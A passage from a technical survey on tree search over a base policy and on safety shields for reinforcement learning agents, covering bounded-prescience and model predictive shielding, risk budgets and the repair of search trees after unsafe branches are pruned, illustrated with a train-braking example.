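because the score that the old tree gave to the next state can't exceed the score that a new search gives it. Applying this inequality repeatedly, as in lines 3 to 5 above, gives W(s) ≤ v_π′(s). Together, v_π(s) ≤ W(s) ≤ v_π′(s), so the search does at least as well as the base policy. In the game, the old tree values the state after a at 540, but a new search from the same state gives only 486, and the inequality fails.

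### The cost of inaccurate leaf values

In practice, leaf values are estimates. If they differ from the base policy's true values by at most ε, and the shortest branch of the tree has h steps, Issakkimuthu and colleagues prove that a search satisfying both conditions can fall short of the base policy by at most

$$v_\pi(s)-v_{\pi'}(s)\le\frac{2\varepsilon\gamma^h}{1-\gamma}$$

For plain rollouts, this follows from the earlier calculation. An error of ε at a leaf shrinks to εγ^h at the root, so each decision can lose up to twice that amount. Adding up the discounted losses gives the factor 1/(1 − γ). The theorem extends the result to every tree that meets the two conditions.

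With ε = 1, the bound takes these values:

| Shortest branch h | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.6 | 194.1 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 180.9 |
| 30 | 0.8 | 147.9 |

These are worst cases, and some are too large to be useful. If each reward is between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 10 with γ = 0.9, so any policy's loss is already below the 14.6 maximum. At ten steps, the search could still lose 70% of the largest possible return. With γ = 0.99, the maximum return is 100, and even 30 steps don't give a useful guarantee unless the leaf values are much more accurate.

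The bound depends on the shortest branch, so stopping early on even one branch weakens the bound, however deep the rest of the tree is.

The result also covers several base policies at once. If every node includes the actions of both a learned policy and a hand-written rule, the guarantee holds relative to each. One set of leaf values can't match two different policies exactly, but the resulting error also shrinks as the tree gets deeper.

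### Limited-discrepancy trees

Sometimes a single departure from the base policy isn't enough. Li and Bertsekas give an example with three states, where the aim is to find a likely sequence of ten moves. From state 1, the process stays there with probability p, which is above one half, or moves to state 2. From state 2, it returns to state 1 with probability p or moves to state 3, where it stays permanently. The base policy always takes the more likely move, so it remains in state 1. With p = 0.6, its sequence has a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006.

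Going to state 3 immediately has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which is 26 times higher. A plain rollout search doesn't find this sequence because doing so requires departing from the base policy twice in a row. When the search tries moving to state 2, the base policy then returns to state 1, and the resulting sequence has a probability of only 0.004. Li and Bertsekas report that looking more steps ahead almost always helps in practice, although it fails to in some artificial examples.

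*Limited discrepancy search*, a method from the 1990s, allows a fixed number of such departures on each path. Issakkimuthu and colleagues turn it into a family of choice functions with these settings:

- H is the depth of the tree.
- K is the maximum number of departures on any path.
- D is the greatest depth at which a departure may occur, where the root has depth 0.
- W is the maximum number of alternatives to the base policy's action at any node.

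At every other point, the base policy decides. Plain rollouts are the special case D = 0. All these trees are consistent by construction. They are also monotonic if the list of alternatives for a given state never gains new actions at greater depth. A simple way to ensure this is to rank the actions by the policy's probabilities and never try more of them at greater depth. The ranking must depend only on the state. If it also depends on the path, as with a recurrent neural network, whose output depends on earlier inputs, an action can enter the list deeper in the tree and break monotonicity.

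If the search considers C possible outcomes of each action, the number of leaves is at most

$$\frac{\big((D+1)W\big)^{K+1}-1}{(D+1)W-1}\;C^H$$

when (D + 1)W is greater than 1. Take ten actions (so W = 9), deterministic outcomes (C = 1) and departures only at the first two levels (D = 1). With one departure per path, the formula gives 19 leaves. With two, it gives 343, although the true number is only 100, because a path can't depart twice at the same node. A full tree of depth 10 would have ten billion leaves. For deterministic problems, the bound doesn't depend on H at all, so the search can look further ahead without adding branches.

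Random outcomes require much more computation. With three outcomes per action and a depth of five, the bound rises from 19 to 19 × 3⁵ = 4,617.

### Results in the Game of Life

Issakkimuthu and colleagues tested these trees on ten problems from a planning competition. Each problem is a grid of up to 30 cells, and each cell lives or dies with a probability that depends on its neighbours. At each step, the agent may bring one cell to life, and its reward depends on how many cells are alive. They trained two base policies to imitate a planner, a linear one and a stronger neural network with three hidden layers. They combined 11 tree shapes, three to five steps deep, with four kinds of leaf value, one of which was always zero. The simulator sampled three outcomes for each action.

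The table gives the reward with search divided by the reward of the base policy alone, for the best configuration.

| Problem | Linear policy | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.57 ± 0.07 | 1.08 ± 0.04 |
| 2 | 1.27 ± 0.10 | 0.95 ± 0.06 |
| 3 | 1.11 ± 0.05 | 0.92 ± 0.03 |
| 4 | 1.51 ± 0.03 | 1.03 ± 0.02 |
| 5 | 1.14 ± 0.03 | 1.00 ± 0.03 |
| 6 | 1.05 ± 0.02 | 0.96 ± 0.02 |
| 7 | 1.54 ± 0.02 | 1.05 ± 0.01 |
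| 8 | 1.21 ± 0.02 | 1.02 ± 0.02 |
| 9 | 1.13 ± 0.02 | 0.96 ± 0.01 |
| 10 | 2.11 ± 0.04 | 1.23 ± 0.02 |

Search improved the linear policy on every problem. It clearly improved the neural network on four problems (1, 4, 7 and 10) and clearly made it worse on three (3, 6 and 9). These results are for the best configuration, so a user who picked a tree shape without testing it first would probably get worse results.

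The three failures don't contradict the theorem, which assumes exact probabilities for every outcome. They occurred on some of the most random problems, and the authors suspect that three samples per action were too few. This is plausible, since a grid of 30 cells can have about a billion possible next states. But they didn't repeat the experiment with more samples, and the inaccurate leaf values could also have contributed. Small errors do more damage when the policy is strong, because other actions offer little improvement to offset a wrong choice.

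Search was also slow. The best configurations took between 0.4 and 10.5 seconds per decision with the neural network.

### Trees that change between decisions

So far, the search has used the same choice function at every decision, but many programs don't. A search that samples at random, for example, may build two different trees from the same state. Issakkimuthu and colleagues extend the guarantee to such programs under two further conditions. Each new choice function must allow every action that the previous one allowed on the same path, and the branches must end in the same places.

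According to the paper, many programs based on Monte Carlo tree search, including AlphaZero, don't appear to meet these conditions. They may still perform well, but on some problems they could make the base policy worse, even without sampling errors. The paper suggests keeping the relevant part of the old tree and building on it at the next step, but leaves testing whether this helps to future work.

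The missing guarantee is a reason for caution, but the paper doesn't show that AlphaZero suffers from the problem. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a search can violate them and still improve on its base policy, as AlphaZero's appears to do. Monte Carlo tree search also scores nodes differently from the theorem, which assumes that each node takes the value of its best child. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rule, which gives each node the average of the simulated returns that passed through it. Oren and colleagues design their own search to approximate policy improvement, but they point out that with approximate values, a better score inside the search doesn't guarantee a better return in the real task.

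*OPTS-TTPO* (2026), which uses tree search to help train policies, contains a related theorem for deterministic environments. If the values are exact and a longer search keeps all the paths that a shorter one has found, more search never lowers the search's own objective. This condition resembles the requirement that later trees keep the actions of earlier ones, but the guarantee is for an agent that follows the selected path without replanning. In the game with states A and C, the agent would earn 486 if it carried out its original plan (a, c, c). It earns nothing because it replans after every step, using a tree that no longer contains the good continuation.

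### Random action sequences

Some searches try random sequences of actions instead of following a base policy. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) calculates how quickly this approach fails, even with a perfect simulator and exact values.

Their example is a chain of states in which one action moves the agent forward and every other action sends it to a dead end for good. The only reward is at the far end of the chain. With A actions and a search depth of n steps, just one of the Aⁿ possible sequences avoids the dead end. If the search tries m random sequences, it finds the good one with probability

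$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{A^n}\right)^m$$

With 10 actions and 1,000 sequences, the probability falls rapidly with depth:

| Depth | Chance of finding the good path |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 10⁻⁷ |

To have a 63% chance at depth 10, the search would need ten billion sequences. A better simulator wouldn't help, since this one is already perfect. Chang and colleagues note that the agent could avoid the failure by acting on the value function. It would compare the ten states its actions lead to and pick the only one with a value above zero.

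Following a reasonable base policy also solves the problem. If the policy picks the right action 90% of the time, a ten-step rollout stays on the chain with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and at least one of 20 such rollouts finds the good path with probability above 0.999.

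## How to check that an action leaves a way out

A no-worse guarantee covers only the return, so a search that must also prevent accidents needs a safety check. The simplest check rejects an action if the next state breaks a rule, but this isn't enough for a train. Suppose a train is travelling at 115 km/h down a steep descent, one metre before the speed limit drops from 120 to 80 km/h. It is within the limit, but no command can slow it to 80 km/h in time. Zhao's simulated train brakes at up to 1.2 m/s². If the descent reduces this to 0.9 m/s², slowing to 80 km/h takes 11 seconds and 293 metres, so the controller would have had to start braking almost 300 metres earlier.

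### Unsafe states and dangerous states

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) calls a state *unsafe* if it already breaks a rule, and *dangerous* if the environment can force the agent from there into an unsafe state, whatever the agent does. The train in the example is in a dangerous state. The remaining states form the "winning" region that Zhao's shield uses.

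A classical shield finds the dangerous states in advance by working backwards:

1. Mark every unsafe state.
2. Mark every state in which, for each action the agent could take, the environment has a response that leads to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

Koenighofer and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone flying between buildings in wind. In one empty cell of the map, the drone can fly north or east, but either way a gust may push it into a building. This makes the cell dangerous, as well as any cell from which the wind can force the drone into it.

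The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the state graph, which grows quickly with each variable added to the state. According to Koenighofer and colleagues, current methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more. Leaving out variables that don't affect safety makes the graph smaller. All the methods below instead simulate only what can follow from the current state.

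A *pre-shield* lists the permitted actions before the agent chooses, and a search can use them as its candidates. A *post-shield* checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it isn't permitted.

### Trying every path to a fixed depth

Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, protected agents that play Atari games. An emulator can play on from the current state and then return to it, but it offers no description of the game's rules from which to calculate a winning region. Their shield therefore looks H steps ahead:

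1. It simulates the trained policy for H steps. If nothing unsafe happens, the agent takes the policy's action.
2. Otherwise, it goes back and tries other actions, looking for paths of H steps that contain no unsafe state.
3. The agent takes the action that the policy ranks highest among those that begin such a path.
4. If no such path exists, the agent takes the policy's original action.

The rule in the paper's introduction requires every continuation of the chosen action to be safe, but the formal definition requires only one safe continuation.

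The method guarantees that the agent starts along a safe path of H steps whenever there is one. The agent can still have an accident, because the path may end just before one. Suppose the train's controller decides once a second and looks five steps ahead. At 150 metres from the lower limit, it still finds a safe path, because five seconds of full braking ends about a metre and a half before the limit changes. One second later, no safe path is left, and the shield returns control to the policy that caused the problem.

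Checking every path quickly takes too much computation as the horizon grows. With n actions and a horizon of H steps, there are up to n^H paths. An Atari game has up to 18 actions, which gives 5,832 paths for three steps, about 1.9 million for five and 3.6 trillion for ten. The check usually takes much less computation than this because the policy's own path is often safe, and the shield stores unsafe paths from one step to the next.

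Giacobbe and colleagues wrote 43 safety rules for about 30 games and tested seven trained agents from 30 starting points per rule. Without a shield, every agent broke 24 of the rules at least once. Looking three steps ahead was enough to fix all the violations the researchers considered simple. In the game Assault, for example, a gun overheats if the player fires too often, and holding fire always prevents this.

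Many other violations remained. With a five-step shield, one agent still broke 26 of the 43 rules in every run, and another broke 21. In Bowling, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the player throws it, far beyond any horizon the method can feasibly compute.

The method also relies on the agent following the safe path exactly. Some versions of the Atari benchmark repeat the previous action with 25% probability at each step. The chance of five steps without a forced repeat is then 24%, so one safe path is weak evidence that the agent will escape.

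### Simulating the way back

A path doesn't need to be long if it ends somewhere the agent can stay safely for good. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) proposes *model predictive shielding*, which uses a fallback policy and an *invariant set* of safe states. Once the agent is in this set, following the fallback policy keeps it there. For a walking robot, the set might contain the states in which the robot stands still. For the train, it could contain all speeds up to 80 km/h, if the brakes can hold those speeds on the descent.

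The check has four steps:

1. The learned policy proposes an action, and the simulator applies it.
2. From the resulting state, the simulator runs the fallback policy for up to N steps.
3. If this run reaches the invariant set without passing through an unsafe state, the resulting state is recoverable, and the agent takes the proposed action.
4. If the run becomes unsafe or runs out of steps, the agent takes the fallback policy's action instead.

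Suppose the train is 340 metres from the lower speed limit, and the learned policy proposes keeping its speed of 115 km/h for another second. That would leave 308 metres, and braking needs 293, so the shield accepts. The policy then proposes one more second at the same speed, which would leave only 276 metres, so the shield rejects it and the train brakes. The previous check had already confirmed that there would be enough room to brake from this point, and the train reaches 80 km/h with 15 metres to spare.

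Bastani's safety proof generalises this by induction. Suppose the current state is recoverable. There are two cases:

- The shield accepts the learned policy's action. The next state is recoverable, because the shield has just checked it.
- The shield rejects the action, and the fallback policy acts. Since the current state is recoverable, the fallback policy can reach the invariant set from here by a safe path. Its action is the first step of that path, so the rest of the path leads there from the next state. If the agent is already in the invariant set, it stays there.

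The next state is recoverable in both cases, so an agent that starts in a recoverable state never leaves the recoverable states, all of which are safe.

The proof has four assumptions:

- The simulator predicts the next state exactly, with no randomness.
- The agent knows its current state, including where the obstacles are.
- The fallback policy really does keep the system safe inside the invariant set.
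- The agent starts in the invariant set, or at least in a recoverable state.

The proof assumes nothing about the learned policy, and very little about the fallback policy outside the invariant set. Because every check simulates the recovery, another neural network can learn to perform the recovery. If that network is poor, the shield rejects more actions, but the agent stays safe. The agent also stays safe if a check runs out of time, because the shield can treat a timeout as a rejection. A check needs at most about N simulated steps, however many actions are available.

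Finding the invariant set is often the hard part. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes the need for a known safe region as a limitation of the whole family of methods. *RECREG* (2026) trains the fallback policy alongside the task policy and uses the fallback policy to estimate the safe region. The fallback policy then has to be good enough from the starting states, which is difficult to ensure early in training.

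Bastani tested model predictive shielding on a simulated cart that had to balance a pole while moving to the right. The learned policy had trained on runs of 200 steps and was perfectly safe on runs of that length. On runs of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states it visited were safe without the shield, but all were safe with it. The shield reduced the reward on the shorter runs, and did so much more without a recovery policy, because the cart could then hardly move. Bastani calculated the invariant set from an approximation of the cart's physics, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the experiment.

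### Planning a better recovery

A fallback policy may be safe but unhelpful. If it always stops in front of an obstacle, the learned policy may keep proposing the same blocked route. Dynamic model predictive shielding, by Banerjee and colleagues, keeps the same check but uses a planner to find a better replacement action that gets around the obstacle. Every state in the plan must be recoverable, so the induction argument still holds. If the planner finds nothing, the agent uses the fallback policy.

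Their theorem limits how much reward a replacement action can lose. Let V\* be the best possible return from state s, and Q\* the return from taking the planner's first action a and then acting as well as possible. The proof shows that

$$0\le V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)\le 2B\gamma^n+\varepsilon_m$$

Here n is the depth of the plan, and B is the largest error in the learned action values that the planner uses as leaf values. The last term, ε_m, is how far the plan falls short of the best plan by the planner's own score. It shrinks to zero as the number of samples m grows, provided the planner eventually finds that best plan. The factor of 2 arises in the same way as in the bound for plain rollouts.

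The exponential decrease with depth matters little for short plans. With B = 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and the five-step plans in the experiments, the first term is 1.90, compared with 2 without lookahead. More accurate leaf values would help more than a few extra steps. The proof also compares the plan with the best sequence of actions, a comparison that holds only if that sequence stays within recoverable states. If the fastest route passes through a state from which the fallback policy can't recover, the planner can't take that route, however deep it searches.

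The benefit varied widely between tasks. In the "double gates" task below, an agent must pass through openings in two thick rotating walls. Each task has two versions, one in which the agent accelerates in any direction and one in which it steers with two wheels.

| Task | Shield uses per episode, fixed fallback | Shield uses, planned recovery | Return, fixed fallback | Return, planned recovery |
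|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double gates, free acceleration | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Double gates, two wheels | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |
| Moving obstacles, free acceleration | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| Moving obstacles, two wheels | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| Car on a hill | 0.0 | 0.0 | 85.1 | 81.2 |

The paper's table gives averages of 90.4 shield uses per episode for the fixed fallback and 21.3 for planned recovery over the eight tasks with moving objects. These match the reported 76% fall, but the paper's text gives different averages (124.1 and 24.7). In the five tasks without moving objects, neither method needed the shield by the end of training.

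Planning took 0.4 seconds on average whenever the shield intervened, in unoptimised code. That is twice a train's usual control cycle.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) applies a similar idea to small grid worlds. Dyna-Q learns a table of action values from both real and simulated experience. The method assumes that a designer supplies a safety controller, which lists the safe actions in each state. If the learned policy would leave the controller's safe region within N steps, the agent copies the action values for nearby states, updates the copy by simulating what would happen with the shield on, and uses the new values to choose an action. The shield still checks that action before the agent takes it, so a planning error can make the route longer but not unsafe.

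In one test, new obstacles blocked the route that the agent had learned. A shield that replaced unsafe moves with "stop" left the agent stuck. With the new method, the agent looped when N = 0 but found a new route when N = 1. Across several starting points, its routes with N = 1 averaged 6% more steps than the shortest route. Increasing N to 2 reduced the excess to 5% but raised computing time from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds per step.

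In another test, a gate opened after a few steps. Stopping and waiting gave the shortest possible route, while the predictive shield took about 5% more steps. Jin and colleagues also explain that moving obstacles are difficult because an obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of their grid.

### Estimating the risk with a world model

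When no exact simulator or ready-made fallback policy exists, the agent can learn both. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a world model called DreamerV3, which learns to predict what happens in a game from its images. They train one policy to earn reward and another to avoid violations. The check works as follows:

1. The reward-seeking policy proposes an action.
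2. The world model simulates 512 futures that start with this action and then follow the same policy for 15 steps.
3. A *safety critic*, a network that estimates the cost of later violations, extends the check to 30 steps.
4. If at least 99% of the futures count as safe, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the safety policy chooses.

The 99% comes from a permitted risk Δ of 10% and an allowance ε of 9 percentage points for estimation error. Let δ be the probability that the error exceeds ε. With an exact simulator, the number of futures m must satisfy

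$$m\ge\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

With a learned model, the requirement is four times as high:

$$m\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

For 512 futures and ε = 0.09, the first formula gives a confidence of 99.95%, but the second gives only about 75%. Reaching 95% with a learned model would take 911 futures. The second formula also requires accurate one-step predictions. For 30-step futures, the probability that the model assigns to any set of next states must be within 0.003 of the true value, whatever the current state. Running more simulations can't make up for a larger error.

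The safety critic estimates danger beyond the end of a simulated future, just as a leaf value estimates reward. It avoids 15 further steps of simulation, in which the world model's errors would accumulate, but it can miss danger. Goodall and Belardinelli count a future as safe if its total discounted cost stays below the discounted cost of one violation at step 30. This works for simulated violations, which either happen or don't, but the critic predicts an average. If a simulated future ends in a state with a 50% chance of an immediate crash, even a perfect critic gives it only half the cost of a crash. With a discount factor of 0.99, that is below the threshold, so the future counts as safe. The method also uses the lower of two critics' estimates, to stop the agent from being too cautious.

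*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) also uses a critic to look beyond the next few steps. The critic estimates the probability that the agent will safely complete a whole multi-step manoeuvre, and it needs no complete model of the environment. In navigation tests, training was considerably safer than with a step-by-step shield, and performance was about the same.

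Goodall and Belardinelli tested their shield on five Atari games, with one training run per game. The table shows total violations during training.

| Game | DreamerV3 alone | With the shield | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 33% |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 92% |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 21% |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97% |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 45% |

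The best scores were about the same or higher with the shield. In Seaquest, the best score rose from 4,860 to 145,550, probably because avoiding damage also helps the player score. But the shield still allowed more than 10,000 violations in every game, and in Enduro, an older algorithm with no shield had fewer violations (108,000) than the shielded one. The world model and the safety policy both learn from scratch, so neither is reliable early in training.

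Even with a perfect model, the check may also block an action too late for the safety policy to rescue the agent, because it measures only the risk of continuing with the reward-seeking policy. Model predictive shielding avoids this by simulating the fallback policy.

### Limiting the total risk

Limiting the risk of each decision doesn't limit the total risk. Koenighofer and colleagues give an example in which the probability of an accident within four steps must not exceed 10%. The agent can stay within this limit by taking a certain risky action at most once. But a shield that allows the action whenever the agent could still be careful afterwards will allow it every time. If each use carried an 8% risk, the total risk over four uses would be about 28%.

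*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) divides a total risk budget among the steps. With a risk of at most 0.0001 per step, the probability of any violation in 1,000 steps is at most 10%.

They combine this budget with Bastani's recovery check. The environment's dynamics are unknown, so the agent learns them with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The check applies the learned policy's action and then the fallback policy, as before, but predicts a region of states for each step instead of a single state. The agent takes the action only if all these regions lie within the safe states and the last one lies within the invariant set.

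The method calculates the regions directly, so it can check for very small risks without sampling. Sampling would take about 460,000 simulated futures per decision to detect a risk of one in 100,000 with 99% confidence, by the formula quoted in the paper. (The paper prints 46,000.) The calculation requires a designer to supply a linear fallback policy and its invariant set. It also assumes that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable and that a bell-shaped distribution describes the prediction errors well.

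Once the model had enough data, the shield prevented all violations in ten simulated control tasks, but some occurred earlier in training. On one obstacle course, the shield's average return was 22.9, compared with 20.2 for Banerjee and colleagues' method and −1.8 for Bastani's, even though both of those had an exact simulator. On a version of the cart-and-pole task, the shield averaged 30.7, compared with 65.1 for Banerjee and colleagues' method.

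For a simulated hopping robot, the invariant set was so small that the shield intervened at every step. The robot stayed upright and earned the full reward for survival, but the fallback policy, not the learned one, controlled it throughout.

### How far ahead to look

The right horizon depends on the check. A shield that enumerates paths needs an H that covers the longest delay between a mistake and the resulting violation, because a shorter H lets dangerous actions through. In model predictive shielding, N only has to cover the time needed for recovery. If N is too short, the shield rejects safe actions, but the guarantee still holds.

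A train braking at 0.9 m/s² needs 37 seconds to stop from 120 km/h, or 185 control cycles of 200 milliseconds. Simulating full braking over that time takes 185 steps, while enumerating every possible sequence with three commands to choose from at each step would produce about 10⁸⁸ paths. Once the horizon N is long enough to cover most recoveries, increasing it further makes little difference. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) describe a similar point beyond which a longer horizon adds computation without making the shield noticeably less restrictive.

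An unlimited horizon often makes no sense for probabilistic shields, because an event with even a tiny probability at every step will happen eventually. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

### When the simulator is wrong

Each method needs different information in advance, and an incorrect model affects each in a different way.

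| Method | Needed in advance | Guarantee if the assumptions hold | Effect of a wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded-prescience shielding | A simulator that can return to the current state; labels for unsafe states | The agent starts along a safe path of H steps if one exists | The path may be unsafe, and there is no fallback policy |
| Model predictive shielding | Exact dynamics; a fallback policy with an invariant set | No violations | The fallback policy may take over too late |
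| Dynamic model predictive shielding | The same, plus a reward model | No violations, and limited loss of reward from planned recoveries | As above, and the planned recovery may be unsafe |
| Predictive shield for Dyna-Q | A safety controller and a list of possible transitions; a separate planning model | No violations | Planning errors cost reward; a missing transition can cause a violation |
| Approximate model-based shielding | Labels for unsafe states | Limited risk over the next steps, with a stated confidence | The risk estimate is wrong, and more samples don't correct it |
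| Recovery with Gaussian processes | A linear fallback policy with an invariant set; smooth dynamics | Limited total risk | Violations can occur if the model underestimates its uncertainty |

The train example shows how a small error in the simulator can make a valid proof fail to keep the train safe. Suppose the simulator ignores the descent and assumes that the train can brake at 1.2 m/s² instead of 0.9, which gives a braking distance of 219 metres. Starting again from 340 metres, the shield accepts three more seconds at 115 km/h and starts braking at 244 metres. The train enters the 80 km/h section at about 87 km/h, although every check passed in the simulator.

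The usual remedy is to assume the worst plausible case. If the simulator assumed the brakes could slow the train at only 0.7 m/s², the train would start braking at least 376 metres before the lower limit. It would lose some time on most days but stay within the limit whenever the brakes performed at least that well.

Some recent shields apply the same principle to learned probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the probabilities from experience and builds the shield from pessimistic values. By default, the shield looks 100 steps ahead and is updated every 1,000 episodes. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as realizable only if the agent always has a permitted way to continue, whichever of the model's possible transition probabilities apply. This is close to Bastani's recoverability,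 but it has to hold for a whole range of models. If the real environment lies outside that range, the guarantee does not apply.

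## What to do with unsafe branches when scoring an action

Zhao's train controller deletes the simulated futures that fail a safety check and averages the rest to score an action. An action can therefore score well because the check has removed most of its bad outcomes.

### How deletion can reward danger

In the braking example, braking (−3.9) beat coasting (−4.7) on an average that covered only the accepted continuation, worth −1.

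Suppose the rejected continuation instead counts as a failure worth −10. The two continuations then average −5.5, so braking scores −3 + 0.9 × (−5.5) = −7.95, and coasting scores higher. The exact penalty hardly matters, because coasting is better whenever the failure is worth less than about −2.8.

More generally, suppose a share p of an action's continuations survives the check and earns m on average, while the others are really worth F. The true average is pm + (1 − p)F, but a search that deletes the failures reports m. It overstates the average by

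$$(1-p)(m-F)$$

This *survivor bias* grows with the share of futures that fail. An action with one safe continuation in ten gets the same score as an action with ten in ten if their safe continuations have the same return. The risky action may even score higher. For example, a train running just below the speed limit will exceed it in many futures but arrive on time in the rest.

### Three ways to treat a rejected branch

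Deleting an unsafe branch assumes that the agent will certainly avoid it, while counting it as a failure assumes that nothing will intervene. The search can also simulate the shield's replacement action and continue from there, which is what a shielded agent does. The table applies all three treatments to the braking example, with an invented replacement action worth −4.

| Treatment of the rejected continuation | Score for braking | Score for coasting | Choice |
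|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | −3.9 | −4.7 | Brake |
| Count it as a failure worth −10 | −7.95 | −4.7 | Coast |
| Replace it with a safe command worth −4 | −5.25 | −4.7 | Coast |

If the replacement were worth −2, braking would score −4.35 and win again, so the result depends on what the shield would do.

Simulating the safe command that replaces a rejected one works best for Zhao's train. The shield stays on for the whole trip and keeps the train in states where a safe command exists, so counting a rejected command as a crash is too pessimistic. Deleting the rejected command is too optimistic, because the policy may well propose it, and the train will then have to do something else. But Zhao's controller picks replacements with a tree search, so an exact simulation would need a search inside the search. A fixed replacement rule, such as taking the closest safe command, would be much faster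 to simulate.

Counting failures in an action's score helps when every option is bad. Tomov and colleagues keep collisions in their driving search and subtract a penalty that grows with the square of the vehicles' speed difference. They point out that an earlier planner's safety filter could reject every trajectory. Even then, a search with penalties can choose the least severe collision.

Deleting an unsafe branch is sound only if the agent chooses the branch, because the agent can then decline the forbidden action and take the best of the others. If chance selects the branch, deleting it can overstate the action's value. Suppose that accelerating on a wet rail earns 5 with probability 0.9 and causes an accident worth −100 with probability 0.1. The action is worth −5.5, but deleting the accident raises its score to 5.

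Deleting unsafe branches is also unsound when the branches are sampled from a policy, as in Zhao's tree, because the policy may produce the rejected action in real operation too. The average over accepted samples is the correct value only if the agent responds to a rejection by sampling the same policy again until the shield accepts an action.

### Repairing the tree after pruning

Monte Carlo tree search often finds unsafe states late. Earlier simulations may already have passed through the same action, and their returns are then included in the averages higher up the tree.

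Several researchers have studied this problem for agents that can't fully observe their situation, such as a robot with noisy position sensors. The agent plans with a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. Programs often represent a belief as a collection of possible states, called particles.

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) adds a shield to POMCP, a standard search program of this type, and compares two versions. The first removes unsafe actions only at the root, before the search starts. The second also checks every simulated step and prunes an action as soon as one of its simulated outcomes leaves the region from which the robot can still reach its goal safely.

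They tested both on simulated grids in which a robot had to reach a target worth 1,000. The robot also had to avoid running out of energy in the refuelling tasks and sampling dangerous rocks in the rock task. The table shows average returns over 10 runs.

| Task | No shield | Shield at the root only | Shield throughout the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, 8 × 8 grid | 972.0 | 977.1 | 980.1 |
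| Refuelling, 6 × 6 grid | 861.4 | 795.9 | 939.9 |
| Refuelling, 9 × 9 grid | 741.9 | −261.6 | 904.5 |
| Rocks, 6 × 6 grid | 1,001.1 | 492.6 | 1,020.9 |

Both shielded versions avoided unsafe states, while the unshielded search entered them in every task. But on the larger refuelling grid, the root-only version scored almost 1,200 points lower than the other shielded version. The root-only version values actions using simulations in which the robot may later take forbidden actions. If the best simulated route runs through a forbidden state, the search can keep steering the robot towards that state, and the shield blocks it each time. The negative return suggests that the robot often failed to reach its target.

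Pruning throughout the tree largely solves this problem, but Sheng and colleagues describe no step for removing the returns that a pruned action has already added to the averages above it. With 40,000 simulations per decision, later results may outweigh those returns, but a search with few simulations has less opportunity to correct the averages.

*Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2024) corrects the averages directly. Its search requires every belief in the tree to be safe with at least a set probability δ. If one sampled outcome of an action fails this test, the search deletes the action and everything below it. This avoids the mistake in the wet-rail example of deleting only the bad outcome.

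The search then corrects the tree from the deleted action up to the root. Let n(h) be the number of visits to node h, S(h) the sum of the returns from those visits, and n(h, a) and Q(h, a) the visit count and average return of the deleted action a. The first correction is

$$n(h)\leftarrow n(h)-n(h,a),\qquad S(h)\leftarrow S(h)-n(h,a)\,Q(h,a)$$

and the new value of the node is S(h)/n(h). The program then replaces the node's old contribution to its parent with the new one, and so on upwards.

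Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, and the search has visited the first outcome 40 times and the second 60 times. From the first outcome, it tried a cautious move 30 times, with an average return of 4, and a risky move 10 times, with an average return of 20. The first outcome's value is then (30 × 4 + 10 × 20) / 40 = 8. The second outcome's average return is 5. Ignoring immediate rewards, the action scores 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.2.

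Now a simulation shows that the risky move can lead to an unsafe belief. After the repair, the first outcome has 30 visits and a value of 4, and the action's score falls to (30 × 4 + 60 × 5)/90 = 4.67. Without the repair, the score would still include the value of a move that the agent will never make.

The repair itself slightly distorts the score because it lowers the weight of the first outcome from 40% to 33%, although deleting a later move doesn't make that outcome less likely. With the original weights, the score would be 4.6. Further simulations can correct this distortion.

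### Planning for the constraint that will apply later

Unsafe actions can also make a search too cautious. Zhitnikov and Indelman compared their method with one that subtracts a penalty for expected danger and adjusts it during the search. That method leaves unsafe actions in the tree and includes exploratory moves in its averages. Close to a hazard, some of these moves will always run into it, so even a good route past the hazard gets a low score.

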